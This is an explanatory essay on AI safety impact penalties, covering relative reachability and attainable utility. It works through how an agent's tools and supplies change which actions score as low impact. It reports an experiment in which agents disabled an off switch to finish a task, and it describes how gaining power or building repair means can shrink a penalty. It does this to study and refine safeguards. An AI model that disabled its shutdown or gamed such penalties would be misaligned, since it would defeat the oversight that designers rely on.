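# How an agent's existing infrastructure changes which actions count as low impact

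## Impact penalties, baselines and what an agent has to work with

An impact measure is a rule for scoring how much an artificial agent changes the world while carrying out a task. Designers subtract the score from the agent's reward so that the agent prefers the less disruptive of two ways to do a job. Researchers in AI safety have worked on impact measures since about 2012, mostly for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The best-known measures are based on what the agent could still do after acting, which depends heavily on the equipment around it.

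The same task may not be equally "low impact" for two agents with different equipment and supplies. Suppose two agents running the same program are each asked to make a steel bracket, a flat piece of bar with two holes in it. The first works in a machine shop with a bandsaw, a drill press, mains power, a rack of steel bar and an account with a supplier who delivers more bar the next day. It saws, drills and sweeps up. The second has a bare concrete floor and a few lengths of raw steel. To make the same bracket, it needs tools to cut and drill the steel, which might mean buying them, borrowing money, building a furnace or persuading somebody to lend it a workshop.

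The natural answer is no. Whether the published formulas imply this, and for good reasons, depends on details chosen with other problems in mind. Several papers touch on the question but none addresses it in full, so much of the answer has to be derived from the formulas.

*Infrastructure* here means everything outside the agent that it can use, including tools, stocks, suppliers, services and access rights. The agent in the shop has a *well-equipped start*, meaning that what it needs for the task already exists and is usable. The agent on the floor has a *bare start* and must first make or acquire what it needs.

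### Why a task needs a penalty

A stated goal leaves out most of what people care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. The reward mentions only the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then need others for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and so on, with no obvious end. An agent whose goal omits these things will accept a major disruption in exchange for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues expect such disruptions to be bad on average because the present arrangement of things tends to reflect what people want.

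Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) make the same point in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* by splitting the reward into two parts. The first covers the task, and the designer can usually write it down. The second covers how to behave in the environment whatever the task is, and it has to include everything that should stay unchanged. A penalty on change is a rough substitute for this second part.

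Impact penalties rest on the hope that "avoid large effects" is a simpler idea than "avoid bad effects", which seems to need a full account of human values. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *low impact* states that hope and then lists many ways it might fail. In one example, an agent has to paint all cars pink and uses self-replicating nanomachines, which keep replicating after the last car is painted. The side effect comes from the means of painting, which the agent made for the job.

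### From lists of facts to the agent's abilities

Amodei and colleagues trace the idea to a 2012 post in which the philosopher Stuart Armstrong asked for help with the mathematics of "reduced impact". In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that a good measure would have to capture every change a human might care about, without so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) scored an agent on its task and subtracted a weighted penalty for impact, a general form that later work kept. They worried about very powerful agents, which could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet. Their main proposal was to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise the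 agent if switching it on shifts the probabilities of those values.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) replaced the list of quantities with *relative reachability*, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. A few months later, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner (2018) proposed *attainable utility*, the most reward an agent could get for a given goal from its current state, and penalised both gains and losses in it. Turner started from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in *our* ability to achieve our goals. Because human ability is complicated to formalise, Turner used the agent's own ability as a proxy, and argued that the proxy gives more desirable behaviour anyway.

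Armstrong and Levinstein's formula has no term for what the agent could do next, so a drill press, for example, counts only as one more fact about the world. Relative reachability and attainable utility are *agent-indexed* measures, meaning that they depend on what the agent itself could do, which a drill press changes directly.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) then tested attainable utility on five small grid puzzles. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of possible states. On one of the easier SafeLife tasks, the default agent with the penalty earned 98% of the reward and caused just over half the side effects of an agent without it.

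*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs, which yields formal guarantees on how often the agent breaks its limit. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one team at the expense of an absent one. In cases set up as traps, the rate of harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%). This penalty is related to the general impact measures, but it targets a specific harm, so the results are weak evidence about them.

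### The vocabulary and the general formula

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, intuitively define a low-impact action as one that made little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. The formula for this uses a few terms from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step decisions.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the steel lies, whether the drill press runs, and how much credit remains with the supplier. An *action* is something the agent can do in one time step. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, so it includes causal rules such as "an order placed today brings a bar tomorrow". The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now. With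 $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as turning the agent off for that step.

The agent's total reward at time $t$ is then

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The *baseline* $s'_{t+1}$ is the state with which $s_{t+1}$ is compared, and the *deviation measure* $d$ gives the distance between the two. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance counts against the reward. (Krakovna and colleagues write $\beta$ for the weight, and Armstrong and Levinstein write $\mu$.) The amount subtracted from the reward is the *impact penalty*.

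Three baselines are in common use:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when somebody switched the agent on.
- The *initial inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing in place of its last action, with its earlier actions left standing.

They lead to quite different behaviour in a place where deliveries arrive and machines run whether or not the agent moves.

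Krakovna and colleagues use a vase and an omelette to show how a penalty differs from a ban. An agent can walk around a vase with only a short delay, so even a modest penalty protects the vase. It can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but a large enough task reward outweighs the penalty for breaking them. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however large the reward.

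### Where infrastructure enters

The formula represents equipment such as a saw, a supplier or a credit line without a separate symbol, partly as facts in the state (the saw is intact, the account is open) and partly as rules in the transition function (a cut takes one step, an order brings a bar). The same physical act can therefore count as two different acts, depending on the agent's equipment.

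Suppose the agent on the bare floor has got hold of a hacksaw, and both agents cut identical bars at the same mark. In the shop an uncut bar is one order away. On the floor, once the steel runs out, no sequence of actions brings back an uncut one. The two cuts might look the same on film, but they start from different states and lead to states with different futures, so a deviation measure that looks at those futures will generally score them differently. (This is a derivation from the general formula. None of the papers works through such a case.)

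The penalty also depends on whether the designer models infrastructure as part of the state or as part of the transitions. If the supplier is a fixed rule, so that an order always brings steel, the model has no state in which the supplier has gone out of business or closed the account. The agent could then ruin the real supplier, and the penalty would not reflect the damage. Infrastructure that the agent might damage therefore has to be part of the state. This is also a derivation, and it follows from the definitions alone.

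An agent's infrastructure affects an impact penalty most directly through the deviation measure, which depends on what the agent can restore or reach. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns pricing the risk of what software agents do, makes this dependence explicit. It defines an action as having a side effect if the action changes some designated outside system, compared with a no-op, and the agent alone cannot freely and instantly reverse the change within set limits of time and cost. The same action can therefore stop meeting this definition if the agent gets a better undo tool.

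Equipment lets an agent repair more, but it also lets the agent do more damage. Turner and colleagues point out in *Conservative Agency* that a factory's expensive machines can make many kinds of widget, so breaking one obstructs many goals at once.

Infrastructure affects the baseline because it helps determine what happens if the agent does nothing. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly stopping may be far from passive if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it. A machine shop has far more processes in which inaction has consequences than a bare floor does.

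A raw impact score means little without a scale, and the usual scales depend on the agent's own circumstances. *Conservative Agency* divides the penalty by the total the agent could attain across its *auxiliary goals* (reward functions that serve only to measure impact) if it took the no-op. A better-equipped shop can increase that total. Turner's 2018 proposal instead used as its unit the impact of making one paperclip on a device built for the purpose, so the unit itself presupposes a piece of infrastructure. Turner added that an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware should have about the same impact budget, but might make several times as many paperclips within that budget.

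The last entry point is the plainest: the number and kind of steps the task requires. For the agent on the bare floor, getting a drill is what breaking eggs is for the cook. Take the stepwise baseline, under which a no-op costs nothing, and ignore discounting. If the bracket pays $r$ once, making it beats doing nothing only when

$$r > \lambda \sum_t d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the deviation at each step. Let the bracket pay 1 and let every step deviate by 0.02, a figure chosen only for illustration. The shop agent needs four steps, for a total of 0.08, and the bare agent needs forty, for 0.8. The bare agent starts work only if $\lambda$ is below 1.25, whereas the shop agent works at any $\lambda$ below 12.5.

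The obvious way to set the weight, which Armstrong and Levinstein describe but distrust, is to start with a very large one and lower it until the agent does something useful. They worried that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously, with no safe range between. The inequality adds a second problem, because a weight found this way suits only the environment where the agent was tuned. If designers tune the agent on the bare floor and then move it into the shop, a shortcut that causes twice the disturbance increases the penalty by only another tenth of the reward.

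For some tasks, no agent starts with the equipment it needs. Naiff and Goel discuss a problem posed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else". Nobody has a machine that can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so "nothing else" must either permit building one or rule out the task, and the wording does not settle which.

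Designers can also change the agent's surroundings without changing its formula. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) starts from an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. Its approach relies on the fact that people can often reconfigure the place where an agent works. Equipping a bare floor before the agent arrives would be one such change.

An action can incur a high penalty without being dangerous. An agent that buys a hand drill, for example, may score badly on some measures and harm nobody. Amodei and colleagues would rather keep a cleaning robot from carrying its water bucket near delicate electronics, whether or not it plans to pour any water out. They also compare an agent locked in a small room with one that has the key. The agent with the key can affect the outside world within a few steps, whether or not it does so. On that view, the risk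 lies in having the means to cause harm, which the agent in the machine shop already had before it cut anything.

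## Relative reachability: losses that can be replaced

Relative reachability measures what an action puts out of the agent's reach, so damage to something the agent can repair or replace counts for little. The agent's ability to do this depends on shops, spare parts and tools. The measure does not account for the means to cause harm.

### One vase or a hundred

Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

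$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

The policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ by following it. The formula uses the best policy, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance outcomes. The reachability discount $\gamma_r$ is above 0 and at most 1, and designers set it separately from the discount on task rewards. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, a state three steps away has $\gamma_r^3$, and a state it can never reach has 0. If $\gamma_r = 1$, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the agent's best chance of ever reaching the state.

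The simplest penalty based on this is *unreachability*, $d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Its flaw is that every irreversible act scores the maximum of 1, so a robot that has permanently broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without adding to the penalty. Krakovna called this a "what the hell effect" in *AI Safety* (2018).

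Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state, not just the baseline:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; z_i) - R(s_t; z_i)\big).$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are all the states of the world. The penalty is the average, over these states, of how much less reachable each one is from the actual state than from the baseline, with any increase in reachability counted as zero. Breaking more things makes more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage.

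The penalty doesn't grow in proportion to the number of things broken, though. Krakovna and colleagues work through a world with two vases that nobody can mend, which has four states. Breaking one vase cuts off the two states in which that vase is whole, for an undiscounted penalty of 1/2. Breaking both cuts off three of the four states, for a penalty of 3/4. Extending this pattern beyond the paper's results gives a penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$ for breaking $k$ vases, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.999 for ten and hardly more for a hundred. An agent that has already had to break ten of a hundred vases for its task therefore incurs almost no further penalty by breaking the other ninety.

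### A vase with a shop nearby

In a simple example, the world has one vase and two states, whole and broken. The agent can break the vase in one step. If there is a shop, the agent can replace a broken vase in three steps; otherwise, it can never replace it. Replacing the vase counts as a single action lasting three steps, so the average excludes any intermediate states. Let $\gamma_r = 0.9$.

The baseline is the whole vase, and the agent has just broken it. The broken state has become easier to reach, from 0.9 to 1, and the formula sets that gain to zero. The whole state had a reachability of 1 and now, with the shop, has $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The penalty is

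$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.729) + 0\big] \approx 0.14.$$

Without the shop, the reachability of the state with the vase intact drops to 0, and the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5$. Kicking the vase therefore incurs nearly four times the penalty in a town with no vase shop. With no discount, the penalty is 0 with the shop and 0.5 without it.

An agent without a shop might still be able to build a kiln and make a vase. Suppose the kiln takes 20 steps and the vase another three. The penalties below for breaking the vase are derived from the published formula, since Krakovna and colleagues have no shop or kiln in their examples.

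| How the agent can replace the vase | Steps | $\gamma_r = 0.9$ | $\gamma_r = 0.99$ | $\gamma_r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one from the shop | 3 | 0.14 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Build a kiln and make one | 23 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0 |
| It cannot | never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a discount, an agent that can make what it needs to replace a loss, however long that takes, gets the same score as one that already has it. For example, an agent that could someday build a kiln scores the same as one with a shop next door. With a discount, these two scores differ by 0.32 at $\gamma_r = 0.9$ but by less than 0.09 at 0.99.

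On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan objected to Krakovna that people can fix vases. Krakovna replied that repair takes time, so with the discount, states with an intact vase are still less reachable than if the agent had walked around it. That is correct, but the remaining penalty may be tiny. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$ with a shop three steps away, it is 0.015, which a slightly shorter path could outweigh.

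There is a decent argument that the shop should lower the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase. Its method rewards the agent for remaining able to do these unknown later tasks. In a deterministic environment, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. On this account, a replaceable vase is a smaller loss because the flowers go in three steps late rather than never. The argument assumes that the shop will still be there when the later task comes up and that the same agent will do it.

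### Is the new vase the old vase?

The sum above has one state called "whole", which covers both the original vase and its replacement. If we split that state, the world has three states: original vase, broken vase and new vase. Breaking the original now makes one of the three states permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 0.33. The penalty is also 0.33 without the shop, because the shop can't supply the original. When states are described finely enough, the shop therefore makes no difference to the penalty.

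Neither description is right for every vase. A cheap one from a chain store is as good as its replacement, and a grandmother's isn't. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues offer a version of reachability for large worlds that gives partial credit for getting close to a state. Its undiscounted form is

$$R_{1,\delta}(x; s) = \max_\pi \lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(x_t^\pi,\, s)}\right],$$

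where $x_t^\pi$ is the state the agent is in after following $\pi$ for $t$ steps from $x$, and $\delta$ is a distance between states that the designer chooses. A distance of 0 earns full credit and a very large one earns none.

In the three-state example, suppose the broken vase is infinitely far from both whole ones. If the new vase is at a distance of 0.1 from the original, the penalty for breaking the original is 0.03 with the shop and 0.63 without it. At a distance of 3, as for an heirloom, the penalties are 0.32 and 0.35. (These figures are again derivations.) The shop greatly reduces the penalty for the ordinary vase but barely changes it for the heirloom, which seems about right. But the penalty now depends mostly on the distance, and somebody has to know which vases are heirlooms to set it.

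### Who pays, and the last vase on the shelf

Reachability falls with the time a replacement takes, regardless of its price. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a state the agent can reach in one step counts as close even if that step brings a large negative reward. An agent with its owner's credit card can therefore treat a very expensive broken vase as nearly intact if the shop is close and the bank balance is not part of the state.

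Limited stock raises a similar problem. Suppose the shop has one vase left and no more on order, and the agent buys only to replace a broken one. If the state includes the shop's shelf, there are four states, since the vase at home is whole or broken and the shelf is full or empty. After the first breakage, the agent can still buy the spare, but it can never again have a whole vase at home and one on the shelf. Losing one of the four states makes the undiscounted penalty 0.25, compared with 0 for a shop that never runs out.

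Breaking the replacement then adds another 0.25 to the penalty. The formula thus gives the same score to the breakage that leaves a spare and the one that leaves no vase anywhere, though most people would mind the second much more. The scores are equal because the formula gives every state the same weight, regardless of what is in it.

Relative reachability treats money the same way as stock. If the state includes the owner's balance and the agent can't earn the money back, buying a vase makes every state with the old balance unreachable. If the state leaves out the balance, spending the money adds no penalty. Similarly, the effect on the next customer, who finds the shelf empty, counts only if the state includes the shelf.

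### Gains count for nothing

No term in the formula can fall below zero, so a state that becomes easier to reach neither adds to the penalty nor offsets a loss elsewhere. The version based on future tasks has the same feature. It compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task. If the real agent reaches a later goal first, it must wait for the reference agent to catch up before it collects the reward, so better equipment brings it neither a gain nor a penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses the one-sided form, averaging only the negative changes.

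Now go back to the agent that could build a kiln. In the two-state world the building incurs no penalty, because neither state becomes harder to reach. Once the kiln is up, however, the penalty for breaking a vase falls from 0.46 to 0.14. An agent that expects to break a good many vases has an incentive to build the kiln first, even if its task has nothing to do with pottery. (A fuller description of the world would add some cost. The clay is gone, and the yard has a kiln in it, so unless the agent can undo both, it has cut off some states.)

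Having the means to repair damage is a sensible precaution, but the penalty depends on whether the agent *could* replace the vase, so the agent may collect its task reward and leave the pieces on the floor. The stepwise baseline even slightly discourages replacing the vase, because doing so moves the broken state from zero steps away to one, for a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.9) = 0.05$.

### Power and the limits on what an agent may lose

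Naiff and Goel generalize this objection. A reachability penalty limits how much ability the agent loses, but a sufficiently powerful agent has so many actions available that it can do something drastic and still reach nearly everything it could before. Gaining power is therefore enough to undermine the limit. The table of vases is a small example. Each step from "it cannot" to the shop gives the agent more power, and when the agent discounts, the penalty falls with each step.

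The argument is more worrying for things larger than vases. An agent that can rebuild a house in an afternoon incurs little penalty for knocking one down, because the agent itself loses nothing. The penalty is small even though the family living there has no home that afternoon.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) looks at agents that build helpers. In one example, a robot gives the only set of legs to a second robot. The first robot can then no longer reach a certain button, so it is penalized for lost ability unless the second robot obeys it. Armstrong concludes that building helpers doesn't get around a limit on lost ability. But such a limit was never meant to stop an agent from becoming stronger.

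Krakovna and colleagues also ran an experiment in a small simulated world where the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless it disables an off switch. With the initial inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the loss-only forms of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the two-sided forms, which also penalise gains. This is probably because staying on increases what the agent can reach, and the loss-only forms don't penalise gains. The result did not hold in a second world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising gains can keep the agent from making changes that people want.

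The strength of the objection depends on what power can restore. No amount of equipment can bring back a dead dog or a burnt letter, so "undermines" is too strong for such losses, provided that the state descriptions distinguish the old dog from a new one. But descriptions that detailed also distinguish this morning's coffee from tomorrow's, and then almost every action makes some state unreachable.

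A defender can answer by weighting the states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about reaching some states much more than others. If the original vase in the three-state world has a weight of 0.8 and the other two states have 0.1 each, breaking the original incurs a penalty of 0.8, whether or not a shop or kiln can supply a replacement. This solves the heirloom problem and could also solve the problem with the last vase on the shelf.

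Choosing the weights may require information about what people value, however, and impact penalties were appealing partly because designers might not need to learn this. On AXRP, Krakovna granted that a useful impact measure is probably impossible without any information about human preferences, and was not sure that learning preferences for this purpose is easier than learning human values in general. A separate impact term might still be easier for people to interpret.

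The other repair Krakovna and colleagues mention is a term for reward costs, though they give no formula for it. Suppose we subtract the price of a vase, worth 0.3 in the agent's reward, from the vase's reachability. The whole vase then has a reachability of 0.429 after the breakage instead of 0.729, and the penalty with the shop rises from 0.14 to 0.29. This accounts for the charge to the owner's credit card, but not for the family's afternoon on the pavement unless the designer remembered to include that in the reward, and designers add impact penalties because they forget such things. The power objection therefore remains unanswered for harms that the agent can reverse but other people have to live through in the meantime.

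### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. They used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for every pair of state and action and so suits only tiny worlds. The agent shifted from fully random to fully learned moves over 9,000 episodes, then ran for another 1,000 without exploring. The experiments combined three baselines with three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility), in loss-only and two-sided forms where these differ. The reachability discount was 0.99 or 1, but attainable utility was tested only at 0.99. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

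For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers actually wanted. A success therefore shows only that some weight works in that world, not that a designer would have found it without the hidden measure or that it would still work after somebody added a shop.

The main test of side effects was the Box world. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move, and a box stands in the way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Either way the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Unreachability is thus at its maximum on both routes, and the agent took the short one under every baseline, for a score of 0 on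 a scale where 1 is the safe route. Relative reachability and attainable utility came close to 1 under every baseline, because a box in the corner cuts off many more states than a box that has moved to the right. (Two other worlds, with conveyor belts, mainly tested the baselines.)

In these experiments, the agent had to learn which states were reachable. It began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and revised this only when it saw a transition happen. It follows from this rule that infrastructure lowers the penalty only if the agent knows it can use it. An agent that had never been to the vase shop would put the penalty for a broken vase at 0.5. After its first purchase, it would put the penalty at 0.14, although nothing about the town had changed.

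Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object to this warm-up period more generally. If the agent learns in a training environment, what it learns may not hold in the real one, and if it learns in the real one, nothing protects the surroundings while it learns. They also point out that relative reachability requires the agent to observe the whole state. If a shop closed last week, for example, both problems could make the penalty far too low.

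Neither the 2018 experiments nor the 2020 follow-up varied the agent's equipment. In every world of the follow-up, the agent could move in four directions or stay put. The follow-up repeated the Box test and added puzzles in which the agent collects coins from behind two or three boxes. An agent rewarded for reversibility caused one side effect per episode in Box, two in the two-box puzzle and three in the three-box puzzle, the same as an agent with no safeguard. An agent with the exact future-task reward caused none in Box or the two-box puzzle, but the computation ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A neural network that approximated the reward could handle all three, and the agent then averaged 0.22, 0.53 and 1.04 side effects per episode.

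The Box world would be an easy place to test how equipment changes the penalty. If the agent had a hook that let it pull boxes as well as push them, it could get the box back out of the corner. The undiscounted penalty for pushing the box into the corner should then fall to zero, and the agent should switch to the short route it avoided before. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, or any other that changes only the equipment available to the agent.

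## Attainable utility: gains from acquiring tools

In the Box world, a hook would let the agent undo damage and put boxes where it couldn't before. Relative reachability doesn't count the second effect, because it sets every gain to zero. Attainable utility counts it, so an agent can incur a penalty for acquiring a tool even if it breaks nothing.

### From states to goals

Attainable utility covers only what the agent can still get. *Towards a New Impact Measure* compares it to the additional dollars somebody could get within a year, as opposed to the dollars they already have. For a reward function $r$ and a state $s$, it is

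$$V_r(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E} \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(s_k^\pi),$$

where $s_k^\pi$ is the state the agent is in after following policy $\pi$ for $k$ steps. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, identifies it with the optimal value function, a standard object in reinforcement learning. The deviation measure is the average change in this value over the auxiliary goals $r_1, \dots, r_m$:

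$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big| V_{r_i}(s_t) - V_{r_i}(s'_t) \big|.$$

The bars make a rise count as much as a fall of the same size. (In practice, Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by a reference amount. The figures below are undivided.)

The attainable utility formula is close to relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if each state has its own auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1, only once, for reaching that state, then attainable utility equals discounted reachability. The two measures then differ only in how they treat gains, which a designer can choose separately.

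The designer still has to pick the auxiliary goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues drew 30 at random, each assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1. In a puzzle where the agent must avoid wedging a crate in a corner, five random goals were enough. If the values of different goals were unrelated, one would expect to draw an enormous number before finding one that resembled "leave the crate movable". Turner and colleagues take the small number needed as evidence that the values are correlated, so that damage to one ability tends to affect many others.

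### Why a gain counts as impact

Turner and colleagues concede that penalising an agent for becoming more capable looks confusing at first, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at the goal its designers actually intended.

Turner argued in 2018 that an agent can depart from doing nothing in two ways, both of which count as impact. It can spend resources on its goal, which makes them unavailable for other goals, or it can improve its position for a wide range of goals. For example, tuning an algorithm for one job changes the agent's other abilities very little, whereas inventing a powerful algorithm that applies everywhere improves its position for almost any goal.

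The second kind of change is the subject of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of such means: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. It adds optionality, which means staying in a position to achieve many possible future goals. A machine shop offers at least better technology, more resources and optionality.

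The thesis has critics. *The Veto Variable* reports Gallow's argument that randomly selected desires only bias an agent toward certain choices and do not guarantee them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines formal results on the subject and objects that the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources was made without extended argument.

The penalty on gains needs a weaker claim than the one these critics attack. It doesn't depend on what the agent will want, only on what the agent could get. Attainable utility is a maximum over policies, and an agent that owns a drill press can always leave it in the corner. So, as long as owning the press has no cost, it can't lower the attainable utility of any goal, and it raises the value of every goal that drilling helps. The rises all have the same sign and can't cancel out. (This is a derivation from the definition.)

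Some auxiliary goals still wouldn't penalize acquiring the drill press. Turner suggested that a single auxiliary goal might be enough for advanced agents, one that gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent remains switched on, because he thought it would measure the agent's power directly. But a drill press doesn't keep the agent running, so an agent with only that auxiliary goal could equip an entire workshop without penalty, unless the equipment also made the agent harder to switch off.

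### No free attainable utility

Turner's 2018 post includes a theorem called "no free attainable utility". Let $u_A$ be the agent's own goal, let $Q_u(a)$ be the most of goal $u$ that the agent could attain after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ be the no-op. The theorem is that if

$$Q_{u_A}(a) \neq Q_{u_A}(\varnothing),$$

then there is some other goal $u$ for which $Q_u(a) \neq Q_u(\varnothing)$. An agent can't change its ability to pursue its own goal without changing its ability to pursue at least one other.

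The proof uses the fact that these goals score histories, which are sequences of the agent's actions and observations. Suppose action $a$ raises the utility the agent can attain under $u_A$. The agent controls its own actions whether or not it takes $a$, so the gain must come from $a$ making some observation that scores well under $u_A$ more likely. Attainable utility should also rise for any other goal under which this observation scores well, and at least one such goal exists. The argument for a loss is similar.

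The last step is loose, because $a$ might also make likely some observation that scores badly under the other goal. The theorem survives, though, by a shorter route. Let $u$ be $u_A$ divided by two. This is a different function, and the agent can always attain exactly half as much of it, so it changes whenever $u_A$ does. (The repair is a derivation and isn't in Turner's post.)

Such a simple example is enough because the theorem is modest. It assumes that the auxiliary set contains every computable goal with values between 0 and 1, whereas a real designer has one goal or thirty. It guarantees that the agent's ability to attain some goal in that infinite set changes, but not by how much, and that goal may be nearly the same as the agent's own. It also covers only actions that change what the agent can attain for $u_A$. The theorem doesn't distinguish a general-purpose machine from a trivial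 convenience. We can expect acquiring a tool to affect attainable utility even for a short list of arbitrary goals because tools are useful for many things, which is an empirical fact.

### A machine that makes any part

Suppose the agent on the bare floor has plenty of raw steel. It can spend 20 steps building a machine that then makes any part in one step. Each auxiliary goal is to make one new part of a particular kind, such as a hinge, a gear or a hook, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent has made it. The discount factor is 0.9. All the figures in this example are derived from the published formula.

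From the bare start, every auxiliary goal is 21 steps away, so its value is $0.9^{21} \approx 0.11$. Once the machine is built, every goal is one step away and has a value of 0.9. Building the machine raises each value by 0.79, so the average rise is also 0.79, regardless of how many goals there are or which parts they involve.

The well-equipped shop already has the machine, so the next part is still one step away after the agent makes its bracket. Every value stays at 0.9, so the penalty is zero.

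| Start | What the agent does | Value of each goal before | After | Penalty on all changes | Penalty on losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Builds the machine | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Equipped | Makes the bracket, with ample steel | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipped | Makes the bracket from the last bar, with more steel five steps away | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Equipped | Burns down the shop, but could rebuild the machine | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
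| Bare | Ruins all the raw steel for good | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The third row shows why there has to be plenty of steel. With no spare bar in the rack, making the same bracket has nearly half as much impact as building the whole machine.

The fourth row is the reverse of the first. Burning down the shop lowers attainable utility by 0.79 per goal. The agent on the bare floor can't cause a loss that large, because it has only 0.11 to lose per goal, but it can gain as much as 0.89, since no value here can exceed 1. The shop agent can gain at most 0.1 per goal and lose as much as 0.9. An agent without infrastructure is therefore penalized mostly for acquiring things, and an agent with plenty of it mostly for destroying them.

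But the two-sided measure gives the builder and the arsonist the same score. A defender could fairly say that the penalty is meant to limit how much the agent changes things, and that both changed the shop equally. The equal scores still create a problem for whoever sets the weight $\lambda$.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the 0.79 arrives in instalments. With $k$ building steps to go, one more step raises each value from $0.9^{k+1}$ to $0.9^k$, a change of $0.1 \times 0.9^k$. The first step adds 0.012 to the penalty and the last adds 0.09. If the bracket pays 1 and the agent discounts its own rewards and penalties by 0.9 as well, each of the 20 instalments is worth $0.1 \times 0.9^{20}$ at the outset. Together they come to $2 \times 0.9^{20}$, and the bracket is worth $0.9^{20}$. So the bare agent builds the machine only if

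$$0.9^{20} > \lambda \times 2 \times 0.9^{20}, \quad \text{that is, } \lambda < 0.5.$$

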